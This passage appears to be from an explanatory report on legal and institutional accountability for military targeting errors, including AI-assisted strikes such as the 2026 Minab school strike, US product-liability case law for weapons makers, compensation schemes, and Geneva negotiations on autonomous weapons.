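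The most detailed evidence on how a modern military examines its own errors comes from the United States. *Mistakes in War*, by the journalist Azmat Khan and the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway, draws on confidential Pentagon assessments that Khan obtained from the air war in the Middle East since 2014. The military had accepted 216 of the more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties as credible, about one in six. Khan and Hathaway found that investigators relied on inadequate video, used incomplete or inaccurate strike logs, and failed to consider credible new information. Many investigators did not know the area and did not look up public information about it.

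Inadequate video is a particular danger with weapons that use cameras to pick their targets. In November 2015, American forces watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position in Amadi, Iraq, and struck the building. According to The New York Times, a military review later found that the object was a child. That error was caught, but investigators may well repeat such a mistake when their main evidence is the same footage that misled the attackers. The risk is greater if they search the recordings using labels from the weapon's own trained network, because a person it labelled as an object will still appear as an object in the results.

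Another weakness is that units investigated their own strikes. In 2019 an American strike at Baghuz in Syria killed dozens of people. An analyst wrote afterwards on a secure chat system, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." The ground unit that had ordered the strike also assessed the civilian casualties. When the incident became public two years later, the military counted 16 fighters and four civilians among the dead. It did not classify another 60 people as civilians, partly on the ground that women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms.

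The assessments come from only one country, which recorded them and had to release some after a journalist sued. Other armed forces may investigate better or, more probably, leave fewer records for outsiders to read. The assessments also concern attacks that people decided on, but the same habits would be enough for a learned targeting error to be recorded as an unexplained malfunction. For example, if nobody compares strike logs from different units, nobody will notice that three drones with the same software have each hit a refuse lorry.

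### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults among the dead. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. An AI-enabled system called Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. People approved the targets, so the school strike was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, and no official has publicly claimed that the missile or the software malfunctioned.

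The likely explanation emerged within two weeks. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps the Pentagon's records on possible targets, had labelled the building a military target back when it still belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. According to Just Security, satellite pictures later showed that the school had been separated from the base some time between 2013 and 2016 and had its own fence, bright paint and playgrounds. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that the use of such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

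Later reports made this look less like an oversight. Commanders bypassed warnings in the targeting databases that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, according to unnamed sources in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to have enough targets ready when the war began. If that is right, an inquiry should ask who bypassed the warnings, and the software's performance would matter little.

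The official investigation has not answered this publicly. The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two, which establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its target, were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts review all the relevant satellite pictures and other intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered this third stage, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One of them said US Central Command, which runs the war, had "locked down" the investigation. Only a few officers could read the interviews with those involved, although other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and might have learned from them.

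A US official gave Cohen a more favourable explanation, saying that a general from outside Central Command was conducting an independent inquiry. This replaced the third stage, and the two could not run at the same time. The general had submitted findings in April, the official said, but the errors went back years and involved many people, so they needed further study. An outside investigator is an improvement on the handling of Baghuz, and a database error that survived for ten years may take months to trace. But Central Command then kept the report, even though the inquiry had examined Central Command's own decisions.

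Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that more than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified account within a week in July, and that the Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing. Admiral Cooper had testified in May that the case was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base, which is hard to reconcile with the satellite pictures of a fenced-off school. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to suggest the missile was American. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor found the report still unpublished on 26 November.

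A tribunal like the one that decided Mekele could probably find the United States liable on what is already known. The claimant could show where the missile fell, what the building was and how old the intelligence was, and the unpublished report would support an adverse inference. But Iran has no obvious court to go to. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and in 2018 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty Iran had been using to sue it there. A United Nations fact-finding mission has opened its own investigation, which one of its members told reporters was at "an early stage", according to Middle East Eye. The mission can publish its findings but can't order the Pentagon to hand over its databases.

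Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, expected in April that the Pentagon would eventually call the strike some kind of "tragic accident", as it had with earlier ones. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), she argues that the fault lay in how the department chose its targets, not in the technology. The secrecy makes her argument harder to test, because without the logs an outsider can't tell whether Maven hid the warnings, displayed them badly or displayed them clearly to people in a hurry. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. At Minab someone apparently did check, but the people who could use the findings to choose the next target were not allowed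 to read them.

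## Who compensates the victims, and what changes are proposed?

A finding that somebody was careless does not by itself compensate the victims. Families seeking compensation usually can't sue the army that fired the weapon, so some have sued the company that made it. The best-known cases are American, and until recently the makers nearly always won.

### Suing the maker

On 27 April 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father argued that the maker, Sikorsky, had designed the escape hatch badly, because it opened outwards and the pressure of the water would hold it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), sent the case back for clarification but agreed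 that makers of military equipment have a special defence. They are not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The maker warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that designing military equipment means weighing safety against fighting power, which is the government's job. If juries could overrule the government's choice, makers would raise their prices to cover the risk. The third condition removes an incentive to hide dangers. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that the government's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect.

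The court gave two examples where the defence would not normally apply. If an official orders a stock helicopter by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way its hatch opens. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature.

An army that asks for 95 percent accuracy and lets the supplier choose the training images, as in the wedding example, has ordered something like the air conditioner, so the supplier's defence should fail. The defence would be much stronger if army officials had approved the images. A company that retrains a model after the army has approved it may also be unable to show that anyone in government approved the version that killed people.

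The third condition is weak, however, because it covers only dangers that the supplier knew about. A supplier whose drone attacked every civilian column in the test would have to warn the army if it noticed this, but not if it never looked at the errors.

Wartime claims have been harder to win. Relatives of people killed when a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies behind the ship's Aegis system. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Congress lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but not over the combat activities of its forces in time of war. The judges held that this exception covers undeclared wars and would protect the government even if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

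They reasoned that fear of lawsuits might make sailors hesitate in battle. They also thought that it would make little sense to compensate only the victims of American negligence when war has so many innocent victims, and that few Americans would want to punish sailors for trying to save their own lives.

The companies could not claim the government's immunity, but the judges still protected them by holding that neither the government nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to "those against whom force is directed as a result of authorized military action". As part of their reasoning, they wrote that the airliner had failed to communicate its civilian status, although the Navy's own inquiry had found that the plane's transponder sent a civilian code throughout.

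It is unclear how this rule would apply to a learned targeting error. In the wedding example, the army authorised attacks on armed convoys, but the software directed an attack at somebody else. Judges would probably treat the launch as the authorised action and protect the supplier. But the reasons for the rule don't apply well to a supplier. An engineer who picks training images in an office isn't deciding under fire, and more caution at that stage would not make any soldier hesitate.

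American soldiers and their families have done no better. On 29 January 1991, near the border between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, a Maverick missile from an American aircraft hit a US Marine vehicle. The families of six Marines who died sued the maker, Hughes, alleging that a manufacturing defect had sent the missile off course, which would be a malfunction in the ordinary sense. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the suit, *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), before the families could obtain any of Hughes's records.

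Judge Letts gave several independent grounds for his ruling. He extended the makers' defence to manufacturing defects in advanced weapons with no civilian counterpart, and to any weapon used in combat. He accepted the government's claim that the missile's capabilities and the pilots' orders were state secrets, which left both sides without the evidence they needed. He also held that courts should not examine how the military treats its own soldiers in war.

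Letts argued that in wartime a country may gain more from fast production than from defect-free weapons. But he conceded in a footnote that, as far as anyone knew, all the equipment used in the Gulf War had been made in peacetime, so haste could not excuse this missile. His argument would fit a targeting model better, because its maker might have to retrain it overnight when the enemy changes its camouflage. His rule about advanced weapons fits less well, at least for a cheap drone with a shop-bought computer and a general-purpose vision program, because much of that drone has civilian counterparts.

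The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed these protections on 22 April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, permanently disabling a soldier, Winston Hencely. The Army mainly blamed Fluor's lax supervision. Hencely sued the company, but the lower courts ruled against him because the case arose from combat. The Supreme Court revived his suit by six votes to three. The majority held that working in a war zone does not protect a contractor from being sued over conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that such trials could force commanders to testify about secret wartime decisions.

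According to an August 2026 briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the ruling overturns the broader tests that some appeals courts had used, and Congress could restore the protection by passing a law. The majority did not mention Koohi, and Fluor was supervising workers, not making weapons, so the idea that nobody owes a duty of care to the people under attack may survive. But a maker that relies on the government's authority will now have to show that the government authorised the choice that caused the harm, which will be difficult if no official ever saw the training images.

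State secrets may then be the main obstacle. Hencely's case did not depend on them, but the government could still withhold a targeting model's training data and test results, so a family could win on the legal question and still lose the case for lack of evidence.

### Prosecuting the developers

The lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack asked in 2014 whether developers of autonomous weapons could be liable for war crimes. The question is reasonable because developers settle in advance much of what a soldier would otherwise decide on the battlefield. But a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and a developer may have finished work years before the war began. Prosecutors would also usually have to charge a developer with helping someone else's crime, and that charge would fail if nobody at the front had committed one.

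Rebecca Crootof's *War torts* (2016), published ten years before she criticised the Pentagon over Minab, reaches a similar conclusion. She considers liability clear when a person deliberately programs a weapon to commit a war crime. Otherwise, programmers, designers and manufacturers are liable only if they wilfully contributed to the crime, and she counts recklessness as wilful.

Frequent updates weaken the objection about timing. A company that retrains its software during a war is acting during the conflict, and may have seen footage of earlier strikes. Suppose the maker of the colonel's drones learned that they had hit three refuse lorries, then sent out an update without testing whether it helped. A prosecutor could show what the company's engineers knew and when. But the case would still need a court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt, and someone in the company who personally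 saw the risk.

### Money without an admission

Governments sometimes pay victims *ex gratia* ("as a favour"), without accepting that they owe anything. The United States did this after Flight 655. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld noted in a separate opinion in the Ninth Circuit's ruling that the United States deliberately avoided acknowledging wrongdoing. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian passengers, with $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each of the others. In return, Iran dropped its case at the International Court of Justice.

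After the American attack on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, the payments were far smaller, at $6,000 for a death and $3,000 for an injury. No rule justifies giving one airline passenger's family as much as 50 Afghan families, but unlike the Afghan families, Iran had a case before an international court.

Victims can get such payments quickly because they don't have to find a court that will hear them, prove that anyone was careless or wait for secret records. An officer can pay within weeks, when a family most needs money for medical care or a new roof. But the payer decides whether to pay and how much, and the family may never learn what happened. Payment for a "malfunction" can also be made without anyone checking whether that explanation is true.

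Such payments are also rare. Congress has authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on them, but the Pentagon spent none of it in 2020. Azmat Khan, reporting on more than 1,300 American assessments of civilian casualties, found fewer than a dozen payments.

### Paying whether or not anyone was at fault

In 2016, Crootof proposed making states strictly liable for serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons, so that the state that used the weapon would pay for the harm regardless of how careful it had been. She argues that such weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without any person acting intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody should go to prison for those. She calls them "war torts", after tort law, the part of civil law that deals with compensation for injuries.

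Her scheme could leave victims of a malfunction without compensation, because it requires a violation even though it doesn't require proof of fault. Some lawyers think an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the ban on attacking civilians. If they are right, a state that had tested its drone well could argue that the wedding strike broke no rule and that it therefore owed nothing.

Yaël Ronen, an Israeli specialist in international law, had already argued in 2009 that an attacking state should compensate civilians for incidental harm even if its attack was lawful. The proposal was not limited to autonomous weapons. In 2022, Crootof similarly extended her war torts to civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts of war.

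A treaty already works this way for satellites. Under the space liability convention of 1972, a state that launches an object into space is "absolutely liable" for damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. For damage to another spacecraft, the claimant has to prove fault. The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who pays | For which harm | What the victim's side must show |
|---|---|---|---|
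| Ex gratia payment | The state, if it wishes | Whatever the state accepts | Enough to persuade the army |
| Crootof, 2016 | The state that used the autonomous weapon | Serious violations of humanitarian law | The violation and the harm |
| Ronen, 2009 | The attacking state | Incidental civilian harm, even from a lawful attack | The attack and the harm it caused |
| Crootof, 2022 | The state that caused the harm | Civilian harm from lawful or unlawful acts of war | The act and the harm it caused |
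| Space convention, 1972 | The launching state | Damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight | The space object and the damage it caused |

The convention had its main test in 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over north-western Canada and scattered radioactive debris from its nuclear reactor. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up and claimed about six million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million without admitting liability.

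Canada did not have to prove why the satellite had failed and dropped a reactor on Canadian territory, or that any Soviet engineer had been careless. A claim that the satellite had malfunctioned would have been no defence, because liability did not depend on fault. Even with this strict rule and a clearly responsible state, Canada waited three years and recovered about a fifth of its costs.

The comparison with weapons is limited. Governments that signed the convention could expect to pay rarely, because satellites aren't supposed to hit anyone, whereas an army at war expects to cause damage every day. The convention also lets only states bring claims, so a family depends on its government's willingness to act. The families at Zaporizhzhia can apply to the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, but the register can only record claims, not pay them.

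### Would compensation make things worse?

The most obvious objection to holding makers liable is that they would pass the cost on to the government, as the majority in Boyle predicted. There is already some sign of this in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), which reported after Hencely's victory that defence contractors were poised to rethink their risks and prices.

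Without compensation, though, the cost falls on the people the weapon hit, who had no say in buying or using it. If makers charge more for a weapon that often picks the wrong target, armies have a reason to choose a better one. Cost is a much stronger objection to Ronen's broader scheme, which could ruin a poor country defending itself against invasion. One answer would be to make the aggressor pay for the incidental harm both sides cause, but governments would then argue about who the aggressor was.

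A narrower scheme raises the fairness problem that the Ninth Circuit pointed out. If a state compensates people hit by a drone but not people hit by a pilot, two families on the same street could be treated differently because of the guidance system. This is a good argument against limiting strict liability to autonomous weapons permanently, but not against starting with them, because their victims will find it hardest to prove that a person was at fault.

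Some critics fear that compensation would become a licence to harm, with armies treating dead civilians as a business expense. Whether it does depends partly on the amount. Suppose an army plans 1,000 drone attacks, 2 percent will hit the wrong target, and each of these 20 attacks will kill two civilians. A better targeting check would cost $2 million and halve the number of errors, saving 20 lives:

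| Payment for each death | Total without the check | Saved by adding the check |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $240,000 | $120,000 |
| $200,000 | $8 million | $4 million |

An army that cared only about money would skip the check if it compensated victims at the Kunduz rate, but would pay for the check if it had to compensate them at the higher rate. Small payments are therefore closer to a licence than large ones. The better reply is that payment would not make an unlawful attack lawful. Courts still convict insured drivers of dangerous driving, and they should still convict a commander who ignores three reports of the same error, even if the victims are compensated.

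The objection about admissions is harder to answer, because an army that must pay for every admission has a reason to admit less. The American military accepted only about one in six reports of civilian casualties even when it rarely paid. Supporters can reply that under strict liability a state need not admit carelessness, so its officers might speak more freely about what went wrong. But the state would still have to admit that the weapon was its own. Canada could identify the Soviet satellite, but a cheap drone with consumer parts may leave little to show who launched it. Strict liability would work best with a duty to keep launch records and adverse inferences against states that won't produce them.

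### What governments have agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting the elements of a possible agreement. In a United Nations transcript, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described the adoption as agreement on the basic elements for defining such weapons and their use.

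Much of the draft repeats existing law. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) prohibits attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons and requires users to follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. It also bars states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures.

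The March 2026 version stated that responsibility cannot pass to a machine and referred to a "chain of human command and control". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the first point but argued that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control over the weapon. In den Bosch told Reuters that month, in a report that ThePrint carried, that some states want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability.

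The draft is weaker on reliability. States agreed in 2019 that risk assessment should be part of designing, testing and deploying these weapons, but the talks have not produced a maximum error rate or a required level of confidence in tests. One section of the March draft listed measures that states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked for that phrase to be deleted because it implies that the measures are optional.

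The wording on human control caused the most difficulty. The December text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Another United Nations transcript records that Greece later accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In a third transcript, Turkey stated that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. If other governments read them the same way, the phrase adds little to existing law.

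In October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of two years (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries had wanted to finish a year earlier. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject.

On 21 November, the member states agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). But they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Whether the rules will be binding therefore remains open. Most states want a binding agreement, but the United States and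 Russia are reluctant, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

### Would the draft change a malfunction case?

The draft would change very little for the families in the wedding example. It does not create a fund, a right to compensation or a rule about who must prove what. It rules out the argument that nobody is responsible because the machine is, but existing law already gives that argument little support. A state could still argue that it owes nothing because it tested the drone properly and the error was unforeseeable.

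The wording on human control could matter more if governments read it strictly, for example as requiring that an operator be able to stop an attack, at least in a city. Sending a Molniya without an antenna into Zaporizhzhia would then be a breach from the moment of launch, and it would hardly matter whether a jammed control surface or a bad route took it into the wall. On Turkey's reading, the same launch might be lawful if its planners had limited the drone's targets and area carefully enough.

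Russia might also argue that the draft did not cover the Molniya. In January 2026 the chair put "identify" back into the definition, alongside "select and engage", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A person had identified the filling station, and the software was meant only to find the tanks. The chair added a paragraph to address the fear that "identify" would narrow the definition, so the argument might fail, but a government's lawyers could still make it.

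A Red Cross proposal would make a bigger difference. ICRC (2026) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to allow the rest to attack only objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a filling station becomes a military objective only through its use or purpose. The rule would have barred Russia from sending the drone to choose a target at any filling station, even one that fuelled army lorries, so Russia could not defend the strike by claiming a malfunction or a mistake about who used the station. The rule would also be easier to enforce than a standard of reliability, since investigators could check compliance using a list of target types like the one Ukraine found in the drones' code.

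It would not, however, require compensation for the families unless negotiators added that duty. It would also bind Russia only if Russia consented, because each protocol to the convention applies only to the states that accept it.
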